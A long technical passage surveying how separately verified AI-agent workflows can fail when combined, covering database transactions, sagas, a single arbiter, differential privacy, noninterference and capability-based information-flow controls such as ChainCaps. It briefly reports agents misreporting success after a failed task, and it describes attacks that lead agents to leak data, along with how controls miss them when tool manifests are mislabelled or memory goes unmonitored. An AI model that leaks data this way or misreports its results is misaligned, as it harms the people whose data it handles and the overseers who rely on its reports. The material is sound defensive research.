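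The gap between 58% and 2% probably overstates how hard composition itself is. DafnyBench, one of the single-function benchmarks, sets a different task, because it leaves the contracts in place and asks for missing hints and invariants inside the functions. The preliminary version also tested old models, such as GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The best single model's score on DafnyBench has since risen from about 68% to about 89%, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026).

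How the models work may matter as much as which models they are. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the verified programs for the preliminary version piece by piece, with up to ten rounds of corrections from the verifier, and succeeded in 564 of 1,200 attempts (47%). When the same model had to restore the contracts in a selection of those programs, with eight separate attempts at each, it succeeded on 3.3%.

More recent systems do use the verifier's feedback. *SpecSyn* (2026) breaks a program into segments, writes specifications for them and refines those that are too weak. It handled 1,022 of 1,421 target properties in open-source programs. *VERDICT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives every function in a C program its own agent. Each agent guesses the contracts of the functions that its own function depends on and starts its proof immediately. When the real contracts arrive, it checks the proof again.

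The agents can also negotiate changes to the contracts. Suppose a function that reverses an array calls another that swaps the elements at positions i and j, and the swap function's contract needlessly requires i ≥ j. The reversing function's agent can ask for that requirement to be dropped. In other cases, a caller's agent asks for a stronger promise, or an agent adds a requirement to its own function's contract, and the callers' agents then have to recheck their proofs.

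Lin and colleagues tested the system on a program that reads security certificates, with 20,423 lines and 210 functions. Experts had previously spent months verifying the program by hand. The table gives the results with Claude Opus 4.5, averaged over three runs. Preguss is an older system that finishes each function's contract before moving on to the functions that call it.

| System | Proved: no runtime errors | Proved: contracts and other specifications | Time |
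|---|---|---|---|
| VERDICT | 100% | 90.6% | 339 minutes |
| Preguss | 58.3% | 59.6% | 4,209 minutes |
| SpecSyn | 23.5% | 45.8% | 1,063 minutes |

These percentages aren't comparable with DafnyCOMP's because they measure the share of individual proof goals proved, whereas DafnyCOMP counts a program only if the whole program passes. A program with 90.6% of its specifications proved would fail. Lin and colleagues also aimed mainly to rule out errors such as invalid memory access, which needs weaker contracts than proving full correctness. Still, the result is strong evidence that language models can write contracts across function boundaries.

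Negotiation was important in programs with long chains of calls. When Lin and colleagues stopped callers from requesting changes, the share of specifications proved in two parts of the certificate program fell from 99.7% to 81%. This is a problem for a company whose workflows come from different teams and already have fixed specifications, because nobody can ask an earlier team for a stronger promise. The company would do better to allow changes to the old specifications and recheck the affected proofs after each one.

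Functions that call one another are also an easier case than workflows that interleave. A caller waits for the function it calls to finish, so the contract has to describe only the start and end of the call. Payments and refunds would need rely and guarantee conditions for everything in between, and neither DafnyCOMP nor Lin and colleagues' experiments tested whether models can write those conditions.

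## Can transactions or a single arbiter make separately verified workflows safe together?

Transactions or a single arbiter can make separately verified workflows safe together, for any invariant that every workflow preserves when it runs alone. Databases have relied on this since the 1970s. The result is harder to apply to AI agents, because their tasks can last minutes or hours and often have effects that no database can undo, such as a sent email.

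### As if one after another

A transaction is a group of steps that a database treats as one unit. *The Notions of Consistency and Predicate Locks in a Database System* (Eswaran, Gray and colleagues, 1976) gives the example of a transfer between two bank accounts. Partway through, the money has left one account and hasn't reached the other, so a rule that the total must stay the same can't hold after every step. It has to hold when the transaction ends, and other transactions shouldn't read the state in between.

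An execution of several transactions is serializable if it is equivalent to running them one at a time in some order. Each transaction reads what it would have read in that order, and the final state is the same.

Now let I be an invariant, and let Tᵢ(s) be the state that workflow i leaves if it starts in state s and runs alone. Suppose that for every workflow i and every state s,

I(s) ⇒ I(Tᵢ(s)).

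Then if I holds at the start of a serializable execution, it also holds at the end. A serializable execution ends in the same state as running the workflows one at a time in some order. In that order, the first workflow starts in a state that satisfies I and leaves another such state for the next workflow, and so on by induction to the last. I therefore holds at the end of the real execution too.

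In the budget example, I is the cap, sA + sB ≤ 100, and each workflow's check and spending form one transaction. If payments comes first, refunds reads a total of 60, finds that 45 more would make 105, and stops. If refunds comes first, payments stops. In the run that overspent, both workflows read a total of 0. That can't happen in either order, so a serializable database doesn't allow that run.

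To add a twenty-first workflow under this scheme, a company needs a proof about only that workflow, but the proof must cover the global invariant as well as the workflow's own spending.

Each workflow must also preserve the invariant whenever it starts from a state where the invariant holds. In Khan's booking example, an agent books a flight for 14 June after the user has moved the trip to the 21st. If the workflow that changes the date never reads bookings, this run is serializable, because booking first and then changing the date gives the same result. But when a booking already exists, that workflow breaks the rule that bookings match the trip, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

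Transaction boundaries also matter. Suppose an agent checks the budget in one tool call and pays in another, and each call is a separate transaction. The second transaction adds 60 without checking the budget, so it doesn't preserve the cap, and the total can reach 105 even on a fully serializable database.

The classic way to enforce serializability is two-phase locking. A transaction locks each item before using it and takes no new locks once it has released one. Eswaran and colleagues prove that these rules are enough. Suppose transaction 2 uses an item after transaction 1 has changed it. Transaction 1 must have released its lock on the item before transaction 2 locked it, and transaction 2 can't have released any lock before then. So transaction 1's first release came before transaction 2's. This is true of every such pair, so ordering the transactions by first release gives an equivalent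 serial order.

Locks can cause deadlock. If payments and refunds both lock sA and sB for reading, neither can write until the other releases its locks, so the database has to cancel one of them and restart it. Optimistic concurrency control lets transactions run without locks. Before a transaction commits, which makes its changes final, the database checks whether any data the transaction read has changed and, if so, restarts the transaction.

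### What weaker isolation loses

Many databases offer weaker guarantees so that more transactions can run at once. A common one is snapshot isolation, which Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues (1995) defined in *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels*. Each transaction reads from a snapshot of the data taken when it started. It can commit only if no transaction that committed in the meantime wrote any of the same items.

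If payments and refunds run this way, both snapshots show a total of 0. Payments writes 60 to sA and refunds writes 45 to sB. These are different records, so both transactions commit and the total is 105. Berenson and colleagues call this write skew. In one of their examples, a day's tasks may add up to at most eight hours. Two transactions each find seven hours planned and each add a one-hour task, which makes nine. *Serializable Snapshot Isolation in PostgreSQL* (2012) gives a hospital example in which two doctors are on call and two transactions each take a different doctor off call after checking that there are two, which leaves none.

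If payments and refunds updated one shared total, both would write to the same record and the database would reject the second commit. Keeping separate records protects against lost updates, but it also makes write skew possible.

Snapshot isolation is weaker than serializability, though the two are easily confused. The 1992 SQL standard described its isolation levels by listing three anomalies, and Berenson and colleagues showed that snapshot isolation rules out all three, on a strict reading, without being serializable. *Aurora DSQL* (2026) describes an Amazon database that supports only snapshot isolation, and reports that write skew limits which business rules its transactions can enforce. The database's designers help customers arrange their data so that any two transactions that could together break a rule must write to the same record.

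### When no coordination is necessary

Some invariants hold even if the workflows never wait for each other. *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)* (Bailis, Fekete and colleagues, 2014) gives the exact condition, invariant confluence. Suppose two copies of the data start from the same state and run different transactions, keeping an invariant I true at each step, until they reach states D₁ and D₂. The transactions are invariant confluent if, for every such pair of states, the merged state D₁ ⊔ D₂, which includes the changes from both, also satisfies I.

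Adding to spending under a cap fails this test. Two copies can reach valid totals of 60 and 45, but the merged total is 105, which exceeds the cap. Lowering the recorded spending passes, because merging two reductions gives a total lower than either copy's total. The table restates some of their results in office terms.

| Rule | Operation | Safe without coordination? |
|---|---|---|
| Spending stays under a cap | Add spending | No |
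| Spending stays under a cap | Lower the recorded spending | Yes |
| Invoice numbers are unique | Use a particular number | No |
| Invoice numbers are unique | Use any free number | Yes, if each copy has its own range |
| Every invoice names a supplier on file | Add an invoice | Yes |
| Every invoice names a supplier on file | Delete a supplier | No |

Bailis and colleagues prove that a system that always answers requests, and whose copies eventually agree, can keep I true without coordination if and only if its transactions are invariant confluent. If they are, each copy can check its own changes and merge later. If they aren't, two copies that lose their connection can both accept changes that make I false once merged, because neither can detect what the other has done and both must still answer requests.

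Quotas work because they replace a rule that fails the test with two rules that pass, as long as each quota has only one spender at a time.

The condition is useful because many rules meet it. In TPC-C, a standard database benchmark, ten of the twelve invariants do, and a prototype that exploited this processed orders 25 times as fast as earlier systems. But the analysis protects only the invariants that someone has written down. Bailis and colleagues advise using serializable transactions instead unless the list is known to be correct and complete.

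### When a transaction lasts minutes

If each transaction holds a lock for d seconds, at most 1/d conflicting transactions can finish per second. A database transaction may take a few milliseconds, but if an agent locks the budget while its language model runs for three minutes, the company can make only 20 payments and refunds an hour.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many failures blamed on poor communication between AI agents are stale reads and lost updates, and that these long pauses make both more likely. They cite a system in which several coding agents completed 63.3% of tasks when each had its own working copy of the files, and 55.5% when they shared one. A single agent completed 57.2%.

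Separate copies don't solve the whole problem. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records a failure on a live computing cluster. One agent was repairing services that ran a faulty version of their software while another was setting up a trial copy of one of those services. The first agent listed the services before the trial copy existed, and the second read the version number before the repair. The trial copy was left with the faulty version, though both agents reported success. Running the agents one after the other, in either order, would have given the copy the right version. The two agents never wrote to the same thing, so a rule against shared writes would not have prevented the failure.

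Lyu and colleagues then compared several methods on ten pairs of office and cluster tasks, chosen so that the agents would conflict. They ran each pair ten times per method, using DeepSeek v4 flash, a cheap model.

| Method | Speed compared with one at a time | Tokens compared with one at a time | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | About 1.5× | About the same | Correct in only 13% of runs |
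| Two-phase locking | 1.04× | Substantially more | 0.81 deadlocks per run |
| Optimistic control | 0.93× | 1.83× | 0.95 restarts per run |
| CoAgent | 1.4× | 1.15× | Wrong in about 5% of runs |

When conflicts are common, the classic methods are hardly faster than running the agents one at a time, and they cost more. Agents are especially prone to deadlocks and restarts because they read so much before they start work. The classic methods would do better on tasks that rarely conflict.

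CoAgent sets an order for the agents at the start and lets them all run at the same time. If an earlier agent changes something that a later one has already read, the system notifies the later agent, which uses its language model to decide whether the change matters and to repair only the affected work. If writes arrive in the wrong order, the system undoes them and reapplies them in the right order.

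Lyu and colleagues prove that the result is serializable, but they assume that a notified agent always judges correctly what the change affects. The agent misjudged this in five of the 100 runs. The spending cap is no longer guaranteed if only a language model's judgement protects it, so the payment tool should still check the total itself.

### Sagas

*SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed another way to handle long tasks. A saga is a sequence of short transactions T₁, …, Tₙ. Each commits and releases its locks as soon as it finishes, so other work can run between them. If Tⱼ fails, the system runs compensating transactions Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₁ to undo the earlier steps in reverse order. For example, a saga that books a flight and a rental car but can't get a hotel would cancel the car and then the flight.

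However, other workflows see a saga's intermediate states and act on them. Suppose the agent has refunded 45, so sB = 45 and sA = 0. The bank reports that the refund bounced, and a saga lowers sB to 0. Payments now has room under the cap for its bill and spends 60. The bank then reports that the customer did receive the refund after all. The saga compensates by setting sB back to 45, which brings the total to 105. This compensation breaks the cap, even though lowering sB never could. Each compensation therefore needs its own proof that it preserves the invariant, and no such proof is possible here because the money is already spent.

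*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) makes compensation part of an agent's policy. This approach has the same problem, because undoing one agent's work may require coordination with others that have acted since. The paper also identifies rollback as the feature where current systems fall furthest short of its design.

Someone also has to supply the compensations, the steps that reverse each tool call. *SagaLLM* (2025) applies sagas to groups of language-model agents. According to *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026), it relies on a language model to find these steps. If the model picks the wrong step, it adds a second error to the first.

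### Holding back what can't be undone

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) sorts tool calls by whether the system can undo or delay them. A hotel reservation goes ahead immediately because the agent can cancel it. No compensating action can recall a sent email, so Atomix holds the email until the transaction commits and meanwhile reports to the agent that it is in the queue. Atomix also holds bank transfers until the transaction commits. The transaction can commit only when all earlier work on the same resources has finished and nothing the transaction read has changed.

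Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with 500 emails that should not have been sent, for example because a later step failed. Sagas sent 400 of them and Atomix sent none. Both sent all 500 emails in a matching set that should have been sent. Two older methods also stopped every email in the first set, but needed more code for each tool.

In another test, four agents worked on one customer order, some trying to cancel it and others to change its address. With no protection, there were 4.97 rule violations per run. Locking the order during each tool call barely reduced this, to 4.91, because the agents planned between calls. Holding the lock for the whole workflow prevented every violation, but the agents waited 112 milliseconds on average, even though their planning was only a short simulated pause. Atomix also prevented every violation, without the waiting.

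These results depend on every call going through Atomix and on developers describing the tools correctly. If a developer labels an email as reversible, Atomix sends it at once. When Mohammadi and colleagues tried this, 300 of the 500 bad emails went out. When they described the affected resources too narrowly, 66 of 200 runs broke a rule.

Even if all the descriptions are right, a transaction can still be left partly done. If it ends with a bank transfer and an email, Atomix has to release them one after the other, and the second can fail after the first has gone through. Atomix can then only retry, stop and report what happened. To prevent this, the bank and the mail server would have to support a commit protocol, which most such services don't.

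Some systems use the term "transaction" for something weaker. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) presents a data-analysis agent that commits a step only after validating it. To validate a step, the agent combines execution errors, a language model's review of the work, and a measure of how much the evidence raises the model's confidence, calculated from the probabilities of the words it generates. The agent scored 10.6% better than the best existing ones. But the theorem about serializable executions requires each step to preserve the invariant, and a confidence score can't prove that it does.

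### One arbiter

Sterling's architecture, Agentic Redux, instead sends every change through a single arbiter. Each agent sees only the part of the state it needs and proposes changes to the arbiter, which sees the whole state and is the only component that can alter it. The arbiter is ordinary program code, not a language model. For each proposal, it works out the state that would result and checks it against a list of invariants. If all of them hold, it commits the change. Otherwise, it rejects the proposal or refers it to a person, depending on which invariant failed.

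Payments and refunds can both prepare their proposals while the total is 0. The arbiter commits the payment of 60, then rejects the refund of 45 because it would bring the total to 105, over the budget. The language models do their slow work in parallel, and the arbiter then handles one proposal at a time, checking and committing it in a single indivisible step. That step is short, and the budget isn't locked while a model is running. If a proposal is rejected, the agent's work on it is wasted.

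Sterling built the system for medical billing in Arizona, where the public insurer limits how many detailed drug tests it pays for. It covers three in 90 days for a patient who has been abstinent for more than 90 days, and one a week for a patient who has just relapsed. Suppose a patient has a negative detailed test on 23 March. On 26 March a quick test finds opioids, and the clinic orders another detailed test. The billing agent still lists the patient as abstinent for more than 90 days and concludes that the insurer will pay. But the relapse has changed the limit to one a week, and the last detailed test was three days ago, so the insurer won't pay. No agent made a mistake given the information it had. An arbiter that sees both the billing and clinical records can catch the problem.

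Sterling proves two main theorems about the architecture. The first is that if the initial state satisfies the invariants, so does every state the system can reach, whatever the agents propose. This holds even if agents hallucinate or follow an attacker's planted instructions. It also holds if the code that computes a proposal's effect has bugs, because the arbiter checks the resulting state. The second theorem is that every decision adds exactly one entry to the audit log, with a reason if the arbiter refused, and nobody can change an entry afterwards.

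The theorems don't cover an invariant that is badly written or missing. They also concern the state as the arbiter records it, so an unrecorded refund can still take the real total over the cap. Somebody else has to make sure that outside facts are recorded correctly. The theorems don't address whether work eventually gets done, which Sterling leaves to a later paper. A person who decides a referred case may also commit a change that violates the invariants.

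Cases referred to a person can cause long delays. The proof assumes that all other activity stops until the person decides, so that the decision applies to the current state. Sterling considers this realistic for a doctor deciding how to respond to a relapse. In a company's accounts department, one disputed refund could delay every supplier payment overnight.

The arbiter also concentrates trust in one place. This helps because a short program that checks a list is much easier to verify than the agents are. But if the arbiter stops, every workflow stops, and if any agent has its own password for the bank, the theorem no longer applies to the money.

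### Writing the global invariants after all

Someone still has to write the arbiter's list, work that verifying each workflow separately seemed to avoid. Sterling calls an invariant cross-cutting if no single agent sees enough of the state to check it, as with the spending cap. Sterling has a language model derive the invariants from a human expert's formal description of the field. The expert can then follow a typical case from start to finish and look for forbidden steps that no invariant blocks.

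The list of invariants can be short for a narrow field. Sterling's list has nine for reporting security flaws to software makers, including a limit on how many reports one maintainer receives in a given period. The list could be very long for a general-purpose agent. Eswaran and colleagues expected a full list of the rules a system depends on to be as big as the system itself.

Serializable transactions have an advantage here because they preserve every invariant that each workflow preserves when run alone, including those nobody has written down. In the cluster failure, an arbiter would have needed a rule that the trial copy must run the same version as the original service. A serializable system would have prevented the failure without that rule, because the failure doesn't occur when the two agents run one after the other, in either order.

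A company could combine transactions with a single arbiter by having the arbiter also reject any proposal based on data that has since changed. The arbiter would then need a list of the data each proposal relied on. If that list included everything the agent had read, the arbiter would reject many proposals because of changes that didn't affect them.

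## Which harms can no single workflow's specification rule out?

Some harms can arise even when every workflow's proof stays valid. A total can grow too large over many runs, an outsider can work out a secret from answers that are each harmless, and two capabilities can be dangerous only in combination. Transactions don't prevent these harms, because running the workflows one after another can cause them too. An arbiter can prevent them only if someone gives it a rule about the whole agent, and for confidentiality such a rule is hard even to state.

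### Limits on one run and totals over many

Hong and colleagues' rule that refunds above $50 need approval works well within one run of a refunds workflow. But if the agent owes a customer $90, it can pay $45 in each of two runs, and no manager sees either refund. If each run spends at most c, then n runs spend at most nc, so total spending has no limit unless something also limits n. For example, a thousand refunds of $45 would all comply with the rule and cost $45,000 in total.

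Whether a limit on a total is a safety property depends on how much one trace covers. If a single trace records everything the agent ever does, "refunds this month stay under $5,000" is a safety property, and a counter that every run updates can enforce it. If each run has its own trace, the runs can together exceed the limit without any single trace violating it. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, give the example of a secret split into k shares, where anyone who has all k can reconstruct it. A system that outputs one share per run doesn't disclose the secret in any single run, but after k runs an observer may have all the shares.

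The remedy is to keep a record that persists across runs. Because the runs share this record, the agent has to check and update it in one indivisible step, as with the joint spending cap.

### A privacy loss that adds up

A counter also needs a unit, which money has but disclosure usually doesn't. Suppose a company's reporting workflows may publish payroll totals but never an individual salary. In May one workflow publishes the total for a department of 50 people. In June another publishes the total for the same department after one person has left. If nobody else's pay has changed, anyone can subtract the second total from the first to get that person's salary, although both workflows obeyed the rule.

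Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006, measures this kind of loss. A program M adds random noise to its answers. It is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for every set S of possible answers,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

If ε is small, every answer is almost as likely with one version of that person's record as with the other, so the answer reveals little about the person.

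Suppose two workflows answer questions about the same people, with independent noise and losses of ε₁ and ε₂. The probability of a particular pair of answers is the product of the two probabilities, so changing one person's record can multiply the pair's probability by at most exp(ε₁) · exp(ε₂) = exp(ε₁ + ε₂). The losses therefore add up, even if the second question depends on the first answer. If one workflow has a loss of 0.1, changing one person's record changes the probability of an answer by at most about 11%. Twenty such workflows have a total loss of up to 2, so the same change could multiply the probability of their combined answers by up to about 7.4.

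In 2010, Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan proved a tighter bound on the total privacy loss from a long series of answers. For 100 answers with a loss of 0.1 each, simple addition gives a total of 10, while their bound gives about 6.3 if one accepts a one-in-a-million chance that the loss is larger.

Each new workflow weakens the guarantee, but by a known amount. A company can set a total budget of 1, give ten workflows 0.1 each and refuse further questions once they have used it up. Unlike a monthly refund budget, this one can't refill while the data stays the same, because the company can't take back answers it has given. The method also suits only statistics. Noise would make a refund confirmation useless, because the confirmation has to contain one customer's exact details.

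### Why confidentiality involves more than one run

Suppose a research workflow may read a confidential file and a correspondence workflow may send email. The research workflow never sends anything and the correspondence workflow never reads files, so both satisfy Schneider's rule against sending a message after reading a file. An agent that runs both can break the rule by reading a file in the first workflow and then sending an email in the second. Checking the rule on the agent's whole trace would prevent this, but it would be far too strict, because after reading one file the agent couldn't send any email, even to order lunch.

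The company wants the file's contents to make no difference to what outsiders see. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer formalised this in 1982 as noninterference, which requires a run's public outputs to stay the same when all its secret inputs are removed. Nobody can check this from a single trace. Suppose the agent reads a file about a merger and then sends an email that cancels Friday's meeting. If it would have sent the same email without the file, nothing has leaked. If it cancelled the meeting because of the merger, the email is a clue to it. The trace is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing what the agent would have done in a run without the file.

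Clarkson and Schneider call requirements of this kind hyperproperties. A system whose set of possible traces is T has an ordinary property P if T ⊆ P. A hyperproperty H is a set of sets of traces, and the system has it if T ∈ H. So whether a trace is acceptable can depend on which other traces are possible.

A runtime check that blocks some runs can therefore create a leak, even though blocking runs never makes a system violate a safety property. In one of Clarkson and Schneider's examples, a system outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, so the possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. If only the runs that output the secret bit remain, the output reveals the secret. Similarly, an agent that answers reporters' questions about a merger with a random yes or no reveals nothing, but it would start to leak if a check blocked its false answers.

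Other confidentiality requirements don't have this problem. Observational determinism requires that if two runs look the same to an outsider at the start, they look the same throughout. Every violation shows up in a pair of partial runs, so removing runs can't cause a violation. Clarkson and Schneider define a k-safety hyperproperty as one whose violations always show up in at most k partial runs. They prove that one can verify such a hyperproperty by proving an ordinary safety property of k copies of the system running side by side.

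To check observational determinism, one would give two copies of a workflow's model the same public data but different secrets, then prove that their public outputs always match. If the constraint model has 20 states, the two copies together have up to 400 pairs of states, which is still easy to check. This can show that one workflow is secure, but two secure workflows may still leak secrets when they exchange messages.

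### Secure workflows that leak when connected

*Specifications for Multi-Level Security and a Hook-Up Property* (McCullough, 1987) addressed this problem for computers that handle both secret and public information. *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), which McCullough co-wrote, gives an example that can be restated in terms of office work.

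Two workflows handle confidential complaints. Each publishes, at the end of the day, whether the number of confidential messages it sent and received was odd or even. Each can also send dummy messages, which count toward the total, so the published result is compatible with any number of real complaints. An outsider who sees only one workflow learns nothing about the complaints.

Now suppose the workflows are connected so that each sends its dummies to the other, and one signals the other when to stop counting. Both workflows count every dummy, one as sent and the other as received, so the dummies no longer hide anything. Without complaints, the two results always match, so if one workflow publishes "odd" and the other "even", the outsider knows that at least one complaint came in. This example leaks very little, but Brackin and colleagues warn that combining several slightly leaky systems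 can produce a very leaky one.

McCullough's solution was a stricter requirement called restrictiveness. One first decides which states of a workflow count as equivalent, meaning that they differ only in secret information. The workflow is restrictive if:

- it accepts every input in every state;
- inputs with the same public part take equivalent states to equivalent states;
- whatever it can output from one state, it can match from any equivalent state with an output that has the same public part, and the resulting states are again equivalent.

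A secret input on its own then can't affect anything an outsider sees later. The complaints workflow that receives the signal to stop fails this test. If a complaint arrives just before the signal, it changes the result the workflow publishes, and the workflow has no time left to send a dummy.

Brackin and colleagues prove that connecting two restrictive systems gives a restrictive system. The proof goes step by step, showing that whenever one system sends the other a message, the condition on the sender's outputs guarantees what the condition on the receiver's inputs requires. So each workflow's owner can check restrictiveness without seeing the other workflows, and if every workflow passes, the connected system is restrictive too.

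McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, studied which other confidentiality properties still hold when systems are combined. Abadi and Lamport's rule for combining promises doesn't apply to these properties, because it covers only properties of single traces. McLean described each property by a way of building a new trace from existing ones. A system has the property if the new trace is always one of its possible traces. The table shows whether the combined system has each property when both parts have it.

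| Property | What must also be a possible run | Parts side by side | Output passes one way | Output also comes back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | The secret events of any run with the public events of any other | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Noninference | Any run without its secret events | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Generalized noninterference | The secret inputs of any run with the public events of any other, and some secret outputs | Holds | Holds | Not always |

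In *The composability of non-interference*, Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) also proved that noninterference is preserved when systems are composed without feedback, and gave a way to preserve it when systems are connected with feedback.

An AI agent's workflows easily form feedback loops through shared memory. For example, the payments workflow may write a note, the refunds workflow may read it and write a reply, and the payments workflow may then read that reply. A company can avoid this by letting data pass only one way between workflows. It could also require separability, but that is very strict because it forbids public events from affecting secret ones. McLean points out that a separable system couldn't record public events in an audit file that it sends out on a secret channel.

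*Hypercontracts* (2021) extends contract theory to these properties. One can derive a contract for a combination of two components from their information-flow contracts, then use the quotient to find what a further component must add to meet the overall requirement.

This is harder to prove about a language model, because once a model has read a secret, the secret may influence any word it writes afterwards. A workflow whose model sees both secret and public data would probably fail a test like restrictiveness, so practical systems limit where the model's output can go.

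### Capabilities that are dangerous only together

In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Cosimo Spera studies the simpler question of what an agent becomes able to do when it combines capabilities. A capability can be a tool, a service or a kind of access. Spera represents the connections between capabilities as a directed hypergraph, a set of rules (S, T) under which an agent that has every capability in S also gains those in T.

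The closure of a set of capabilities A, written cl(A), is the set an agent ends up with if it starts from A, applies every rule whose conditions are met, adds the results, and repeats until nothing changes. In Spera's example of booking a trip to Paris, an agent starts with two capabilities, understanding the request and looking up the traveller's profile. The closure contains twelve. The last is a discounted bundle, which requires a flight booking, a hotel booking and an insurance quote together.

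Now let F be the set of forbidden capabilities, and call A safe if cl(A) contains none of them. Spera's counterexample has three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, of which f is forbidden, and one rule, ({u₁, u₂}, {f}). Then

cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, but cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}.

For instance, u₁ could be reading confidential files, u₂ emailing outsiders, and f disclosing a file. The research and correspondence workflows are each safe, but an agent that has both can email a confidential file to an outsider.

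This can happen only if some rule has at least two conditions. If every rule had just one, two workflows together could reach only what at least one of them could reach alone.

Checking a whole agent takes little computation. With n capabilities and m rules of at most k conditions each, the time is proportional to n + mk. For 1,000 capabilities and 5,000 rules of up to four conditions, that is about 21,000 basic steps. But someone still has to write the rules, and the check can't find a dangerous combination that nobody has written down.

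Spera also suggests computing all the smallest unsafe sets in advance, so that the system can quickly check any new group of agents against the list. The list can be long. If f requires 20 things and the agent can get each in two ways, the list contains more than a million sets.

Two of Spera's other theorems are wrong as they stand. According to one, deciding whether a given set B is a smallest unsafe set is coNP-complete, which would mean that no fast method exists unless P = NP. But this can be decided quickly by computing the closure of B, then the closure of B with each member removed in turn. B is a smallest unsafe set if the first closure contains something forbidden and none of the others do. The other theorem implies that a capability never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one. The counterexample refutes this, because adding u₂ to an empty set gives the agent one new capability,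 while adding it to {u₁} gives two. Neither mistake affects the closure rule or the counterexample.

### How new the result is, and how much it covers

Spera says the counterexample is, to the best of his knowledge, the first formal proof that safety is non-compositional when capabilities depend on each other jointly. That claim holds at most for his particular setting. McCullough had published on the composition of security properties almost forty years earlier, including in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988), and Owicki and Gries had shown in 1976 that separately correct proofs can fail together. In logic, the counterexample amounts to the fact that the rule "u₁ and u₂ imply f" lets one derive f from u₁ and u₂ together but from neither alone. Spera concedes that this isn't a new mathematical observation, and that security researchers have studied for decades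 how combined capabilities give extra privileges.

Spera also draws too broad a conclusion from the theorem, that no architecture that checks components individually and then combines them has a formal guarantee of safety. Restrictiveness is a counterexample. The theorem shows only that it isn't enough to check whether each component can reach anything forbidden by itself. A different local check would be enough, in which a company agrees on one safe set of capabilities for the entire agent and checks that every workflow stays within it. The workflows' combined capabilities then stay within the set too, and any subset of a safe set is safe. The drawback is that if the set leaves out sending email to outsiders, no workflow can do so.

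Joint dependencies seem to be common. Spera found at least one in 42.6% of 900 task records from two public benchmarks (47.4% for ToolBench and 36.5% for TaskBench). For ToolBench, an automatic rule identified the dependencies, and two people checked a tenth of the records and largely agreed with each other. As of March 2026, Spera had not finished repeating the analysis on two other benchmarks.

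The figure counts cases in which a step needs several earlier capabilities at once. Most such steps are harmless, such as pricing a trip, which requires both flight and hotel searches, so the figure doesn't mean that 42.6% of agents' tasks could lead to something forbidden. The dependencies also occurred within single tasks, so the figure doesn't show how often they connect separately verified workflows.

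The closure rule assumes that an agent keeps every capability it has gained. This is realistic for information, since an agent that has read a file may still have the contents in its context or memory, but not for a password that expires or an approval that works only once. If the agent loses access to the files before it gains access to email, and has kept nothing from them, the closure of both capabilities still contains f, so the rule gives a false alarm, which errs on the side of caution.

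The closure can miss other harms entirely. The rules can't express that losing something is dangerous, as when an agent starts paying invoices without review because the reviewer's account has expired. They also treat permission to refund $45 as a single capability whether the agent uses it once or a thousand times, so the closure can't show that the refunds have added up to $45,000.

### Permissions that can only shrink

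Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, attach permissions to the data instead of the agent. Their system sits between an agent and its tools. Every piece of data carries a list of the places it may still go, such as a staff screen, a particular folder or an outside address. When a tool t produces an output y from inputs x₁, …, xₖ, the output's permissions are

B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ),

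where Pass(t) is the most that the tool's output may ever have. Before the agent sends anything, ChainCaps checks that every piece of data that contributed to it may go to that destination.

In the example of the mail summaries that ended up in a newsletter, mail may go to a staff screen or an internal folder, and public news may go to either of those or to outside subscribers. ChainCaps allows a text that combines them to go only where both may go, so staff can read it but it is kept out of the newsletter. Neither workflow's specification has to mention the other.

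Jiang and colleagues prove that ChainCaps allows data to go to a destination only if every original source of that data allowed it. This holds because each step can only remove permissions. A person can make an exception with a signed release that works once, for one request.

A single secrecy label per item would be less useful, because a company may want staff to see one figure on a screen but not in an email, and another in an email but not on a screen. With m possible destinations, a label system needs 2ᵐ labels to cover every combination, while a list needs only m yes-or-no entries. On recorded runs of Claude Sonnet 4, ChainCaps blocked 58.9% of attack runs and a single-label method blocked 16.7%. Jiang and colleagues built a simplified single-label method for this test, so the test compares the two ideas rather than finished products.

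ChainCaps can't determine which parts of its context a language model used when it wrote something, so it treats the output as if the model used everything. This catches the rewritten mail summaries that ContrAgent would miss, but it also prevents an agent that reads a salary file in the morning from emailing customers in the afternoon. ChainCaps can reset the context's permissions between tasks, which reduced false alarms on difficult harmless tasks from 45% to 20%. The reset is safe only if all data carried from one task to the next keeps its list of permissions. If the agent writes the salaries into a memory that ChainCaps doesn't monitor, the next workflow can read them as if they were unrestricted.

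Jiang and colleagues ran 56 attack tasks and 26 ordinary tasks with five models, three times each. Between 25% and 68% of attacks succeeded without ChainCaps, depending on the model, compared with 0% to 4.8% with it. Agents using ChainCaps still completed 96% to 100% of the ordinary tasks. The attacks that got through mostly involved scripts and system commands, whose effects ChainCaps can't fully track. Every run started in a fresh session, so the test doesn't show how well the permissions carry over when one session stores data for another.

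The results depended heavily on the manifests, the files that describe where each tool's data comes from and where the tool can send it.

| Who wrote the manifests | Attacks blocked | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 100% | 100% |
| People with a checklist | 90.9% | 100% |
| People without guidance | 27.3% | 50% |

Tool manifests now replace the separate proofs, and somebody has to get those manifests right. The change is probably still worthwhile, because each manifest describes only one tool and a company can reuse it in every workflow.

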